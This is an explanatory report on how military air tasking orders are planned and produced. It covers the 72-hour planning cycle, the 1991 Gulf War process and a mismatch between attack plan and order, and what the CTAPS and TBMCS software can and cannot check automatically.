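# Automated air tasking orders and the limits of human review

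## What an air tasking order contains and how it is produced

An air tasking order (ATO) is the daily order that lists each air mission in a theatre of war with its aircraft, times, targets, call signs, codes and refuelling. It normally covers 24 hours. The joint force air component commander (JFACC), who directs a theatre's joint air operations, issues it from an air operations center (AOC), the headquarters that plans and directs those operations. Aircrews from several services, and often from several countries, fly from the same order. *ATOs* (Kitterman, 2019), a US military news story from Iraq, describes it as how allied air forces know when to fly, which airspace to use and what mission to carry out. Pilots still call it the "frag", from its older name, the fragmentary order.

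A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. A mission is one numbered entry in the order and covers one or more aircraft with the same task, so four fighters sent to bomb one bridge make one mission and four sorties. A package is a group of missions that must fly together, such as those four fighters, their fighter escorts, the aircraft that jam enemy radar and the tankers that refuel them all.

Aircraft flew 41,404 sorties in roughly four weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *The Evolution of the Joint ATO Cycle*, a thesis by a US Air Force major (Winkler, 2006). Winkler puts the daily average at about 1,400 sorties and the AOC's staff at about 2,000, or some 1.4 people per daily sortie. Published page counts for such orders are scarce, but simple assumptions give a rough minimum. If 1,400 sorties fly in pairs, the order has 700 missions. At six lines of text per mission, that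 makes 4,200 lines, or 84 pages at 50 lines a page, before any unit headings, remarks or lists of the aircraft due at each tanker.

### The 72-hour cycle

Work on an order starts three days before its first aircraft takes off. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the timings in US joint doctrine and identifies the AOC teams that do the work. In the table, "execution" means the start of the flying day.

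| Stage | Hours before execution | Input | People responsible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 (12 hours) | Joint force commander's guidance | Strategy Division | Air operations directive |
| 2. Target development | 60 to 36 (24 hours) | The directive; target nominations | Targeting Effects Team, Combat Plans Division | Joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL) |
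| 3. Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 (30 hours) | The target list; sorties on offer from units | Master Air Attack Plan Team, Combat Plans Division | Master air attack plan (MAAP), due at about 24 hours |
| 4. Production and dissemination | 18 to 12 (6 hours) | The attack plan | ATO Production Team, Combat Plans Division | The order and its companion documents |
| 5. Execution | 0, then a 24-hour flying day | The order | Combat Operations Division and flying units | Sorties flown |
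| 6. Assessment | During and after the flying day | Mission reports and intelligence | Target/Tactical Assessment Team and Strategy Division | Damage assessments for later target lists |

The cycle begins with guidance from the joint force commander, who commands the land, sea and air forces together. The Strategy Division turns that guidance into an air operations directive, a statement of what the air forces should achieve that day. The JFACC recommends, and the joint force commander decides, the apportionment, the percentage of the total air effort that goes to each kind of work, such as attacks on supply lines, support for troops in contact or defence against enemy aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Air Force's own AOC manual of 2024 begins the cycle earlier, at 108 hours, with a review of longer-range plans. The two timelines match from 72 hours onwards.

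Commanders of the land, sea and air forces then nominate targets, and the Targeting Effects Team ranks them in the joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL), which closes 36 hours before execution. Staffs have done most of this work in spreadsheets and slides, and commands keep separate copies because classification rules and poor communications often prevent them from sharing a file. Version control therefore affects safety, because a planner using an outdated copy will still see a building listed as a target after intelligence officers have moved it to the no-strike list.

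Stage three consists of two jobs that require different skills, weaponeering and allocation. Weaponeering is choosing the weapon and aim points that will have the desired effect on a target. According to the U.S. Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2003), the worksheet for each target records the recommended aim points, the number and type of aircraft and weapons, the fusing, nearby threats and the probability of destruction. Allocation is deciding which available aircraft, weapons and tankers to use for each mission, and when.

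To allocate sorties, planners need to know what is available. Under the 2003 procedures, each service reports in a standard message how many sorties it will fly for its own purposes, how many it can spare and what help it wants from others. The JFACC replies with a message that approves or refuses the requests and allocates the spare sorties. In practice, planners cannot know the exact state of every squadron a day or two ahead, so units commonly promise a fixed number of sorties a day with a general-purpose load of weapons, and AOC planners match targets to those sorties. Planners and the unit have to work out the details together only when a target needs an unusual load. This process produces the MAAP, the plan that matches aircraft and weapons to targets. Winkler traces the MAAP to planners in the 1991 Gulf War.

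The production team then has six hours to turn the plan into an order using the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), the Air Force's software for the job. The order goes out 12 hours before execution, and the squadrons use that time to plan their flights. Once the flying day begins, the Combat Operations Division diverts aircraft as events require. Crews file mission reports, and assessment staff combine these with other intelligence to judge which targets need another attack.

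The stages of producing an order overlap. Between 48 and 36 hours before execution, target development and weaponeering run side by side, so planners choose weapons for targets that may still drop off the list. The daily orders overlap too. If the flying day begins at 06:00, then at that hour on a Wednesday four orders are in hand: crews start to fly Wednesday's order, Thursday's attack plan is due, weaponeering begins for Friday's half-developed targets, and the joint force commander's guidance for Saturday is just arriving. AIAI's *Air Tasking Order*, a definition held by an artificial intelligence institute in Edinburgh and drawn from older joint doctrine, gives the usual number as three, with one in execution, one in production and one in planning. The four services write of "three or more" and warn that any message about "the ATO" must therefore specify which order it refers to.

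The overlap also delays when planners can act on crews' reports. In the example, Thursday's target list closed at 18:00 on Tuesday, so Wednesday's reports come too late to change it. Friday's list closes at 18:00 on Wednesday, so a report from a morning strike might arrive in time, but one from an evening strike has to wait for Saturday's list.

Commanders have complained about this delay for decades. *Beyond Targeting* includes a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion, losing patience with a wait of three or four days to hit targets that had newly become urgent. A separate procedure handles targets that appear at short notice, but it relies on a small reserve of aircraft and cannot absorb dozens of changes. The sources disagree about the cause of the delay. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco blame the complexity of the planning and the limits of the tools.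 Winkler calls the 72-hour cycle a relic of the Cold War, when planners timed air attacks to suit a ground battle against successive waves of Soviet forces, and he objects to staff divisions working one after another. He quotes the air staff's own review of the 2003 campaign, which found that a directive approved 60 hours before execution was often out of date by the time it reached the attack planners 24 hours later. Better software would help a good deal if Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are right, but on Winkler's account the staff would also have to put strategists, targeteers and attack planners in one team.

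### The order and its companion documents

Two other documents go out with the order. The airspace control order (ACO) sets corridors, altitudes and restricted areas, and when each applies. The special instructions (SPINS) contain procedures and rules for checking in with a controller, identifying an unknown aircraft and dealing with a radio failure.

Staffs send the order and the ACO in United States Message Text Format (USMTF), a rigid format that computers can parse. Each line of a message starts with a name that determines what the rest of the line contains. Slashes separate the fields, and a double slash ends the line. The traditional version is plain text, which a radio teletype or fax machine can carry as well as a modern network can, according to the software company Systematic. A newer version puts the same content into XML, a general-purpose markup language for structured data.

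The air tasking order and the ACO are designed for software rather than people to read and leave little room for free text, while the SPINS are mostly prose for aircrew. A program can check the time and place of a refuelling in the order against an airspace reservation in the ACO because both are in known fields. A SPINS paragraph that forbids flights below a certain height near a certain town has no such field, so checking a flight against it requires a person or a program that can interpret English.

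### One mission entry taken apart

The entry below is invented and simpler than a real one. Its layout follows 5jotters' *How to read the ATO*, a guide apparently written by a flight-simulation group. The guide is useful as an illustration of the format but is not an authority on it. In the guide, one line gives a mission's basic data, and further lines give the target's location, the refuelling and the controlling agency. In the entry below, four F-16 fighters fly mission 2417 to bomb a railway bridge.

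| Field | Invented value | What it must agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Mission number | 2417, in package K | No other mission that day has the number; the escort and jamming missions name the same package |
| Aircraft | Four F-16s with two guided bombs each | The sorties and weapons that the unit offered; no other entry may claim the same aircraft at the same time |
| Call sign | LARCH 21 | No other flight uses it; the tanker's entry repeats it |
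| Identification code | 4521 | No other flight uses it; the identification procedures in the SPINS |
| Target | Railway bridge, with coordinates | The JIPTL and the no-strike list; no second mission attacks the bridge by accident |
| Time on target | 09:40 to 09:45 | The times of escorts and jammers; the corridors and restricted areas in the ACO |
| Tanker | ELM 60, track Red, 08:50, 24,000 pounds of fuel | ELM 60's own entry; the position, altitude and hours of track Red in the ACO |
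| Controlling agency | CEDAR, a radar aircraft | CEDAR's own entry and hours on station; the check-in procedure in the SPINS |

The identification code is the number an aircraft's transponder sends when a friendly radar interrogates it. Air defence crews use the code to tell their own aircraft from the enemy's. Assigning two flights the same code, or listing a code that differs from the one the aircrew has set, can therefore put a friendly aircraft at risk.

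Almost every field in the entry depends on others. Suppose a planner moves the attack on the bridge from 09:40 to 10:20. LARCH 21 now needs fuel at about 09:30 instead of 08:50, and another flight may already hold that slot at ELM 60. The escorts and jammers of package K, which have their own tankers, have to move too. The package's corridor out of enemy territory may close at 10:15. If CEDAR leaves its station at 10:00, another agency must take over on another frequency. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe such cascades as the main obstacle to adding targets late in the cycle. In all but the simplest cases, people don't have time to work through the consequences.

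Some conflicts don't show up when entries are compared in pairs. For example, if the tanker ELM 60 has 60,000 pounds of fuel to give away and three flights each expect 24,000 pounds, each flight's entry can agree with the tanker's on call sign, time and amount. But the amounts total 72,000 pounds, so the last flight does not get all the fuel it expects. To find the fault, a reviewer has to add up the amounts in several entries, perhaps dozens of pages apart, and know how much fuel the tanker can spare.

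Many entries have no fixed target. The U.S. Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force distinguish scheduled missions, which have a set target and time, from on-call missions, for which the order gives only a time frame, a probable type of target and a likely place. On-call crews wait on the ground or in the air until a controller sends them somewhere. Winkler reports that in Iraq in 2003, 79 per cent of the aim points struck were hit by missions that took off without a preplanned target, either to search an assigned square of territory or to support troops. A perfect check of every target field in those orders would therefore have covered about a fifth of the aim points struck. Crews without a target still needed the rest of the entry, including their call sign, code, tanker and controller. Winkler writes that in the campaign in Afghanistan that began in 2001, units used the order mainly to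 learn frequencies, call signs and which types of aircraft would be in the area.

### What "automated generation" can mean

A claim that software "generates the air tasking order" can refer to three separate tasks, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

Choosing the allocation is the hardest step. A person or program must decide that the F-16s go to the bridge and other aircraft to the fuel depot, that both can share a tanker, and that a third target must wait for tomorrow. This is the core of the MAAP. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it is well suited to algorithms and compare it with the way FedEx, UPS and Amazon route parcels. The comparison is fair for scheduling but weaker for goals, because a parcel company can score a plan by cost and punctuality, whereas a staff has to weigh one target against another and both against the danger to crews. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave weaponeering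 and tactical planning to experienced people. They also consider access to data a bigger obstacle than software, because the facts an allocation program would need, such as which crews are qualified and which bombs are in store, are often kept in a squadron's private spreadsheet.

The next step is to fill in the details. The plan may say that four F-16s attack the bridge at 09:40 with jamming support. The order must also give them a call sign, an identification code, radio frequencies, a place in a tanker's queue and a controller. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call this work methodical, tedious and error-prone, and easy for a computer. They are plainly right about call signs and codes, which only need to be assigned from a list of unused ones. Refuelling is less clear-cut, because a program may do more than fill in the tanker chosen in the plan. If it picks a different tanker because the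 first is full, it has made an allocation and may have changed which missions can fly.

Formatting the message is the easiest of the three. The software writes out decisions that people or other programs have already made, using the right line names, slashes and field lengths. TBMCS already does this for the order and the ACO. The SPINS also need prose, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a use for language models in writing it. They also see a use for them in producing versions of the documents that omit passages a foreign partner may not see.

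The tasks also take very different amounts of time. Production, which covers both the details and the formatting, takes six of the 72 hours, so a program that did it instantly would shorten the cycle by about 8 per cent. Allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours, a range that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco infer from a 2005 study by three Air Force officers. Nobody has built a system to automate this step, but they expect software to produce a schedule in minutes, and think the whole step, with human review and a few rounds of correction, might then take a few hours.

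Mistakes in the three tasks are found in different ways. A formatting fault should show up quickly, because the receiving software cannot parse the line. A wrong detail, such as a refuelling time that differs between the fighter's entry and the tanker's, shows up only if a person or a program compares the two. A poor allocation can pass both checks, because an order that parses correctly and has consistent entries can still send the bombers to the less important target.

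## Writing the daily order in the 1991 Gulf War

Between 17 January and 28 February 1991, the coalition fighting Iraq flew an average of 2,847 sorties a day, about twice the daily rate of the 2003 invasion. Daily totals ranged from 2,311 on 20 January to 3,279 on 23 February. The 1991 figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), whose report on command and control also describes hour by hour how staff wrote the order. Civilian and military analysts under Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University compiled the survey from wartime papers and interviews. They warn that some of the papers are unreliable and that the staff did not write down or keep everything.

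Lieutenant General Charles Horner directed the campaign as the first wartime JFACC. His AOC in Riyadh, then called the Tactical Air Control Center, grew from a peacetime strength of about 300 people to nearly 2,000, including intelligence specialists. Many of the people who wrote the order were therefore strangers to one another. Brigadier General Buster Glosson led the campaign's planning, and his planners formed the Guidance, Apportionment and Targeting cell, nicknamed the Black Hole. They worked in the basement of the Royal Saudi Air Force headquarters, in a room about 30 by 50 feet that plywood walls divided into eight offices.

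### From a pencil draft to a typed order

The order for 2 February took effect at 05:00 local time. On the staff's normal timetable, planners began work on it at 08:00 on 31 January, 45 hours earlier. They had until 18:00 to turn guidance from Horner and General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, into a master attack plan (the 1991 name for the MAAP). One planner went to the morning shift handover to hear how the previous day's missions had gone. At about 10:00 Horner talked informally with the cell.

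The first draft was a set of handwritten sheets. Each line gave a time on target, a mission number (often still blank), the target's reference number in a Defense Intelligence Agency file, the planners' own short code for it, a brief description, and the number and type of aircraft. The plan did not cover refuelling. In the plan for 21 January, the lines for 02:00 list one F-117 stealth aircraft each for the internal security headquarters, the defence ministry and a presidential palace. Planners typed the plan into a personal computer as it grew, and Glosson signed the finished version.

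At 18:00 the night targeting cell took over the draft. Its officers chose weapons and aim points, grouped missions into packages, assigned call signs and shared out scarce support aircraft such as the F-4G, which attacked air defence radars. They worked informally and without a checklist. The officer responsible for B-52 bombers first checked his targets with intelligence staff for glaring mistakes. He then arranged escorts, filled in the forms and telephoned the bomber units to tell them what was coming. This description rests largely on the experience of Lieutenant Colonel Sanford Terry, who worked in the cell and co-wrote the U.S. Air Force survey.

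Schwarzkopf's meeting took place at 19:00, an hour after the day planners were due to finish, and often led to changes in the draft. Horner later recalled that he and Glosson took notes while Schwarzkopf demanded to know why aircraft were attacking one set of Iraqi units and not another. The night shift then had to work the changes into the draft.

By morning the night shift had produced target planning worksheets, one for each mission that would drop weapons. Each worksheet gave the usual weaponeering details, along with the package, the supporting aircraft with their mission numbers, and the refuelling instructions. Some officers filled theirs in more completely than others.

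The worksheets for 2 February were due at 04:30 on 1 February in the ATO Division, a separate office that had to match the missions with tankers and airspace. The U.S. Air Force researchers describe the refuelling work as very difficult because so many aircraft were in the air at once. The division had until 14:00 to give the last refuelling and airspace details to the operators of the Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS), who typed in the missions and were supposed to transmit the order by 18:00. On this schedule, the attack plan took ten of the 34 hours from first guidance to transmission, the worksheets took ten and a half, and arranging tankers and airspace, typing in the missions and sending the order took the remaining thirteen and a half.

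CAFMS stored the typed entries, distributed the order to Air Force units and carried messages back from them. On 9 February, for instance, one wing used it to report that it lacked the crews or aircraft to fly two missions. People did the allocation and supplied details such as call signs and support aircraft. They copied each decision at least twice, from the plan to a worksheet and from the worksheet into CAFMS, and each time they could catch earlier mistakes or introduce more.

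### Getting the order to the units

At its longest the order ran to about 1,000 pages, although the U.S. Air Force survey notes that this did not happen every day. *Real-Time Mission Tasking*, an essay that argues for replacing the process with a faster one, gives roughly 800 pages. Both figures far exceed the 170 or so pages that a bare-minimum order for 2,847 sorties would need. A page reproduced in the survey shows some of what added length. Many missions have two refuelling lines, a comment describing the target, and a string of letters that refers the crew to remarks for the whole unit, such as which radar aircraft to call.

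According to *Real-Time Mission Tasking*, CAFMS needed up to five hours to transmit and print an order of that length. In the survey's timetable, units received the order at about 18:00, at least 11 hours before the first aircraft reached its target. If printing began at 18:00 and took five hours, they had at least six hours left to plan.

To save time, staffs set up the Mini-ATO Distribution System, which sent the order between personal computers over secure telephones. Leaders of large packages of aircraft needed the same telephones to agree routes and tactics with crews at other bases, so sending the order faster made its missions harder to coordinate. The U.S. Air Force researchers also found that linking computers by telephone degraded the voice service. In late September 1990, before the fighting began, only 65 per cent of users got through to the military telephone network on the first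 attempt. The command had the congestion under control by January, after sharply limiting personal calls home.

Navy carriers had no CAFMS terminals, so aircraft flew the order out to them every day. A carrier might serve in several theatres in quick succession, and no version of the system worked in all of them. The European software, for example, did not work with the terminals used in the Pacific. In August 1990, small jets also carried printed orders each night to some Air Force wings whose communications equipment had not yet reached Saudi Arabia. Those wings later received the order electronically, but the carriers depended on aircraft throughout the war. Whenever planners in Riyadh finished the order late, the carriers had to wait for the flight as well.

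Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur, who commanded the naval forces from a ship, complained to Horner on 23 January that late orders had been "driving all of us to distraction" since the third day of the war. Horner replied that his staff was trying to have each order ready 12 hours before it took effect. He had deliberately let the staff prepare orders in advance for only the first two days, because he wanted the planners to learn to work amid the chaos of war. The trouble therefore seems to have started as soon as they had to write orders during the fighting.

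Glosson blamed the volume of work. He said the system should have supported 1,500 to 2,000 sorties a day, or 2,400 at most, and that by about the tenth day he was asking for more than 3,000. Major General John Corder, Horner's deputy for operations, also remembered the staff struggling at first to finish on time. These accounts all describe late orders, but none gives an average delay in hours.

### When the plan and the order disagreed

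Senior officers and the targeting planners worked from the attack plan and seldom needed the full order. The plan was ready a day earlier and listed the main attacks by time, so a general could see what the air force was trying to do that night. The same attacks were hard to find in the order among the call signs, codes and refuelling times. By the time CAFMS sent the order, the planners were already working on later days.

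The ATO Division rarely saw the attack plan. The planners did not circulate it widely, and the division's officers worked elsewhere and did not know the planners or their procedures. A change made during the night caused little trouble, because the night shift could correct the worksheet. After the worksheets had gone out, a planner had to remember to tell the division about each change. If nobody did, the plan and the order contained different instructions for the same mission.

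This happened with the order for 2 February. The plan sent 20 F-111F bombers to two airfields in western Iraq, 16 to H-3 and four to H-2. Eight other aircraft were to jam radars, attack air defences and guard against fighters. The U.S. Air Force researchers compared the successive documents for the bombers going to H-3.

| Document | First four bombers | Other 12 bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil drafts of the plan | Chemical weapons bunker, with the airfield's reference number | Aircraft shelters, runway and other airfield facilities |
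| Worksheets | Chemical weapons bunker, with the correct number | Hardened aircraft shelters, then other airfield facilities |
| Final attack plan, signed by Glosson | Chemical weapons bunkers, with the airfield's number | Chemical weapons bunkers, with the airfield's number |
| Air tasking order | Chemical weapons bunker, with the correct number | Hardened aircraft shelters, then other airfield facilities |

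Two separate failures produced these differences. In the pencil drafts, a planner had given the bunker the reference number of the whole airfield. The night shift put the right number on the worksheet, but nobody corrected the plan, so it still had the wrong number when Glosson signed it. The planners also reassigned the other 12 bombers to the bunkers after the worksheets had gone to the ATO Division. The signed version has a printed time of 15:41 on 1 February. If the computer's clock kept local time, that was about 11 hours after the worksheets were due and just over two hours before the order was due.

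Apparently nobody told the division. The order followed the worksheets and sent the 12 bombers to the aircraft shelters. It also gave a different attack time from the one in the plan. The logbook of late changes has only one entry for the whole package, about refuelling for the jamming aircraft.

Two of the first four bombers destroyed two of the chemical weapons bunkers, while the other two had laser or radar faults and dropped nothing. Five of the remaining 12 crews reported hits, but their reports do not always identify the target. Cloud prevented the attack on H-2. The U.S. Air Force researchers could not establish whether those five crews had hit the targets in the plan or those in the order. They also could not tell whether the planners learned what had happened, because mission reports did not reach the planning cell regularly.

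A person checking the order alone would have had no reason to suspect a fault, because the targets were real, the reference numbers matched them, and the supporting aircraft had the right tasks. Only someone who also had the signed plan could have seen the fault. Even a program comparing the two documents would have had difficulty, because the typists had put the reference numbers and aim points in the remarks rather than in fixed fields.

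The researchers chose this case and one other at random from thousands. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but a fault found in one of two random picks was probably not very rare. In the other case, a group of F-15E missions on 9 February, the planners also finished the attack plan several hours after the worksheets were due, yet the plan, worksheets and order all agreed.

### Changes after the order went out

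Once CAFMS had sent the order, the Combat Operations Division handled any changes. At first its officers wrote them in a logbook. During the first week of the war they added a printed form, because changes had become too numerous and complicated to coordinate from the logbook alone. The form had spaces for the tanker, the airspace and the radar aircraft involved, to remind an officer who moved a mission who else had to know. According to *Real-Time Mission Tasking*, Glosson often bypassed the system and telephoned wing commanders himself with last-minute changes.

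Any count of late changes taken from the logbook is doubtful, because the U.S. Air Force researchers question the accuracy of its entries and say that it missed some changes. Individual entries still give an idea of the scale. The refuelling change on 2 February is number 58 for that day's order, and a cancellation on 9 February is number 38. If officers numbered the entries in sequence, they logged at least that many changes to each order. The number of missions affected could be higher, since the entry on 9 February cancelled two missions. The log also leaves out changes that planners made before the order went out, such as the new targets at H-3.

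### The dispute over speed and rigidity

Critics complained that the process took too long and that it could not adapt. *Real-Time Mission Tasking* makes both complaints and proposes eliminating the order. Planners would instead brief crews by secure video every three to six hours, using the attack plan as the central document and computers linked across all the bases. The first complaint is well supported. Even on schedule, the flying day started 45 hours after planning began, and a mission at the end of that day flew almost 69 hours after planning began. Arthur, Glosson and Corder all confirm that the staff at first failed to keep to this schedule.

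Some commanders found ways around the order, which suggests that they could not get changes quickly through the normal process. Lieutenant General Royal Moore, who commanded Marine Corps aircraft, said afterwards that the process did not respond well on a fast-moving battlefield and that he had "kind of gamed" it. He entered far more sorties than he expected to need, so that he had aircraft in the air every few minutes, and then cancelled many of them. This padding also made the order a less accurate guide to what would fly. An Air Force liaison officer reported that the naval staff had created a category of "fleet defense" sorties so that they could strike targets that mattered to the Navy and that the regular process had ignored.

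Some of this resentment had little to do with speed. The Marine Corps had long objected to an overall air commander who could take aircraft from its ground troops, and the liaison officer thought the naval staff distrusted the Air Force. Army corps commanders complained bitterly that aircraft were not hitting the targets the corps had chosen. Schwarzkopf answered that the aircraft were his to place where they were needed. A staff that could write an order in an hour would still have disappointed the corps commanders, because Schwarzkopf had different priorities.

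Horner defended the order by arguing that nothing else could hold so large a force together. The Saudi air defence system, which the coalition adopted, could work safely only with a single daily list of flights, and he thought a JFACC had no real authority without one. A Navy captain who wrote a critical report after visiting the carriers conceded that his service had no alternative. The coalition also flew about a fifth more sorties a day than the maximum Glosson thought the system could support. Even on 2 February, when the plan and the order did not match, aircraft from four bases met and reached their targets together.

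These facts are good evidence that the order coordinated aircraft in time and space, but weaker evidence that the aircraft attacked the right targets. The U.S. Air Force researchers distinguish an air force's outputs, such as sorties, from the outcomes it wants, such as a weaker enemy, and warn that commanders at war easily mistake one for the other. They also found that senior officers in the AOC were sometimes wrong about what was happening in the air campaign.

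The F-15E missions of 9 February show that the order could leave room for late decisions. It gave each of eight pairs of aircraft a 15-minute slot and a backup target. The crew of a radar aircraft that tracked vehicles on the ground was to choose the actual target once the F-15Es were airborne. Three pairs received and attacked targets, and the wing cancelled two missions. The other three pairs could not get a target from the radar aircraft. Two of them bombed their backup targets, and the third waited 20 minutes for another command aircraft to find it a target. In this case the order was flexible enough, and poor communications caused most of the problems.

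The coalition's victory does not settle the argument, because Iraq did little to test the process. Horner said that he never had to decide which of several ground units in danger should get the available aircraft. General Merrill McPeak, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said publicly in 1991 that command and control might have collapsed under really difficult combat conditions. In *The Imperfect Storm*, Maguinness (2014) similarly argues that the air campaign succeeded despite poor cooperation between intelligence officers and planners, thanks to overwhelming force, favourable terrain and weather, and an incompetent enemy. The same advantages would have given the staff in Riyadh time to recover from a late order or a bombing mission sent to the wrong part of an airfield.

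## How CTAPS and TBMCS assemble the order

In 1991 the staff in Riyadh copied each mission from plan to worksheet to CAFMS. The US Air Force spent the next decade replacing this process with programs that could pass mission data to one another. The first set was the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System (CTAPS). TBMCS, which the Department of Defense approved for fielding in October 2000, replaced it.

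CTAPS ran on networked workstations, with a separate program for each group of staff. Targeteers built target lists in Rapid Application of Air Power, planners assigned aircraft in the Advanced Planning System, and airspace officers worked in the Airspace Deconfliction System. A new version of CAFMS sent out the order. Ground commanders could also nominate targets through CTAPS and track them in the order, according to *Theater Battle Management Core Systems*, an overview by the website GlobalSecurity.

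The Air Force wanted TBMCS to combine CTAPS with two other systems, one for running flying units and one for intelligence. *Theater Battle Management Core System* (Collens, 2005) is an engineer's account of the attempt. Collens worked for MITRE, a non-profit company that had drafted technical requirements for the system, so he knew the program well but was not a detached observer. By his count, TBMCS contained 76 applications and over 5 million lines of code, and had 64 separately built connections for exchanging data with other systems. Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, was supposed to be responsible for the performance of the whole system, although about 90 per cent of it came from other companies or from the government.

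The applications included the Joint Targeting Toolbox for target lists, the Theater Air Planner for building missions, and Force Level Execution for following missions during the flying day. The MAAP Toolkit, a separate program for drafting the attack plan, came later. Collens and Krause (2005) call the result "automated air battle planning" in *Theater Battle Management Core System Systems Engineering Case Study*, but people still chose which aircraft went to which target. The software stored their choices, supplied or compared some of the details, and wrote the messages.

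### One mission's path through the software

Mission 2417, the invented attack by four F-16s on a railway bridge, shows what the software had to do. Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon describe what TBMCS does but do not list its rules. The software could make some of the checks in this example with its stored data, but neither source has confirmed that it does.

The process starts with a nomination of the bridge as a target and an offer of F-16 sorties. Someone types in the nomination, with its priority and the reason for the attack, unless it arrives as a message from another headquarters' system. The bridge's location and description come from intelligence records. The squadron's offer of, say, 16 sorties arrives in its own message. At this point a program can check that both messages follow the format and that the target's reference number exists, but not whether the squadron will have 16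 aircraft fit to fly.

A fact sheet from Lockheed Martin (2000) describes tools that estimate how likely enemy defences are to detect and engage an aircraft, and others that help planners match aircraft and munitions to a target. The estimates depend on what intelligence officers have recorded about the defences. If a missile battery moved last night and nobody has entered its new position, the program will calculate the danger using the old position.

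Planners then enter the attack plan, which sets the squadron, the number of aircraft, the weapon and the time. The MAAP Toolkit makes it easier to coordinate sorties, missions and targets, according to *Information Warfare* (2005), a short StrategyPage news item on military technology. Because the squadron's offer is in the same system, a program can keep the tally that a person had to keep in Riyadh. It can subtract the four sorties for the bridge from the 16 on offer and warn a second planner who tries to use 13.

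Next comes the filling-in of call sign, identification code, tanker, frequencies and controller. Software can issue the call sign LARCH 21 and code 4521, and it can copy the tanker's position and altitude from the record for track Red, so that nobody has to retype them. A planner still has to decide that LARCH 21 should refuel from ELM 60, or at least accept that choice. (How a program might make the choice itself is a matter for optimising algorithms.)

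Airspace is the part of the plan best suited to an automatic check. Officers enter each reservation as a volume, with a boundary on the map, a lower and an upper altitude, and a start and an end time. Two reservations conflict only if they overlap in all three respects. Altitude or time ranges overlap if each begins before the other ends. Suppose track Red runs from 22,000 to 25,000 feet between 08:00 and 11:00, and the army asks for an artillery zone covering part of the same area, from the ground to 24,000 feet, between 10:30 and 12:00. The two overlap by 2,000 feet and 30 minutes, so the program should flag a conflict. Lowering the zone's ceiling to 21,000 feet or firing only after 11:00 would remove the conflict, but someone has to ask the army which change it can accept.

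The airspace tool can show that planned volumes of airspace are separate, but crews and controllers still have to keep the aircraft apart, because aircraft run late, fly around storms and chase new targets. StrategyPage goes further and says the tool calculates flight paths so that aircraft will not collide, which no check on a plan can guarantee.

Finally, the software reads the missions and reservations from the database and writes them out as the air tasking order and the ACO. *Global Command and Control System*, a 2003 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes how each Air Force wing's own TBMCS programs receive the two documents, parse them and use the contents to manage the wing's flying. A squadron scheduler therefore doesn't have to find LARCH 21 in hundreds of pages and copy out its refuelling time. But the Air Force tested and fielded the wings' programs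 separately from those in the AOC, so the two sets had to stay compatible as each changed.

### Two databases with different timetables

All of these steps depend on data that TBMCS stored in two main places. As their names suggest, the Air Operations Data Base covered the air force's own activity, and the Intelligence Server Data System covered intelligence such as targets and threats. Collens reports that the two followed different standards and that staffs updated them at different intervals. He describes getting their data to work together as the program's most extensive integration job.

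An order can look right but contain the wrong target coordinates if the databases update at different times. Suppose a planner builds mission 2417 at 09:00 using the bridge's listed coordinates, and an intelligence officer corrects them in the intelligence database at 10:00. Until the correction reaches the air operations database, the mission keeps the old coordinates, and each database is internally consistent. Collens does not give the update intervals, so how long the delay lasts is unknown.

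Different standards cause trouble even when both databases are current. If one has a single record for an airfield and the other has a record for each bunker, a program that links them needs a rule for which bunker a planner means. The pencil draft for 2 February 1991, for example, listed an airfield's reference number beside a description of one bunker. A person could see what the planner intended, but a program that matched records by number alone would have accepted the whole airfield.

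TBMCS still improved on what came before. *Theater Battle Management Core System* (Zaharee and Crocco, 2002), a briefing by the program's training and test managers, lists system-wide access to data and a common intelligence database among TBMCS's features. Two large databases that sometimes disagree are easier to manage than separate data stores for many applications.

### What the automatic checks can catch

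A validity check is an automatic test that an entry or plan follows the rules in the software. An order with 2,500 missions contains more than three million pairs of missions, and a program can check every pair for a shared identification code before an officer finishes reading the first page. But it can find a fault only if it has the necessary data and somebody has written a rule for that fault.

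| Fault in or around mission 2417 | What a check would need | Would a check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack time reads 29:40 | A definition of a valid time | Yes |
| Another flight also has code 4521 | All the codes in that day's order | Yes |
| Track Red closes before LARCH 21 arrives | The track's hours from the ACO | Yes, if a rule compares the two |
| Three flights expect 72,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker with 60,000 | The tanker's total and a rule that adds up the amounts | Only with that rule |
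| Nobody entered the jamming mission that the package needs | A rule that such packages must have jammers | Only with that rule |
| Two of the four F-16s broke down overnight | A fresh report from the squadron | Only after the squadron reports |
| The recorded coordinates belong to a different bridge | An independent and correct position | No, if the error is in the database itself |
| The bridge matters less than a target the plan leaves out | A judgement about the campaign | No |

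The first two faults are tedious for people to find and easy for software, so automating those checks clearly helps. Whether software catches the faults in the middle of the table depends on how much of the staff's knowledge somebody has turned into rules. An experienced planner notices a strike package without jammers because he expects to see them. A program that only compares existing entries will pass the package because there is no jammer entry to compare.

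More rules also produce more warnings, some of them about things the staff intended. Two missions against the same bridge may be a duplication, or the second may be there in case the first misses. The program can flag the pair, but somebody who knows the plan has to decide whether to delete one.

No consistency rule can catch the last two faults. If the database holds the coordinates of the wrong bridge, automatic transfer copies them into the plan, the order and the squadron's own records, which then all match. Retyping introduced errors in 1991, but it also made a person look at the number. Automatic transfer reduces copying mistakes but gives the staff fewer chances to notice errors already in the database.

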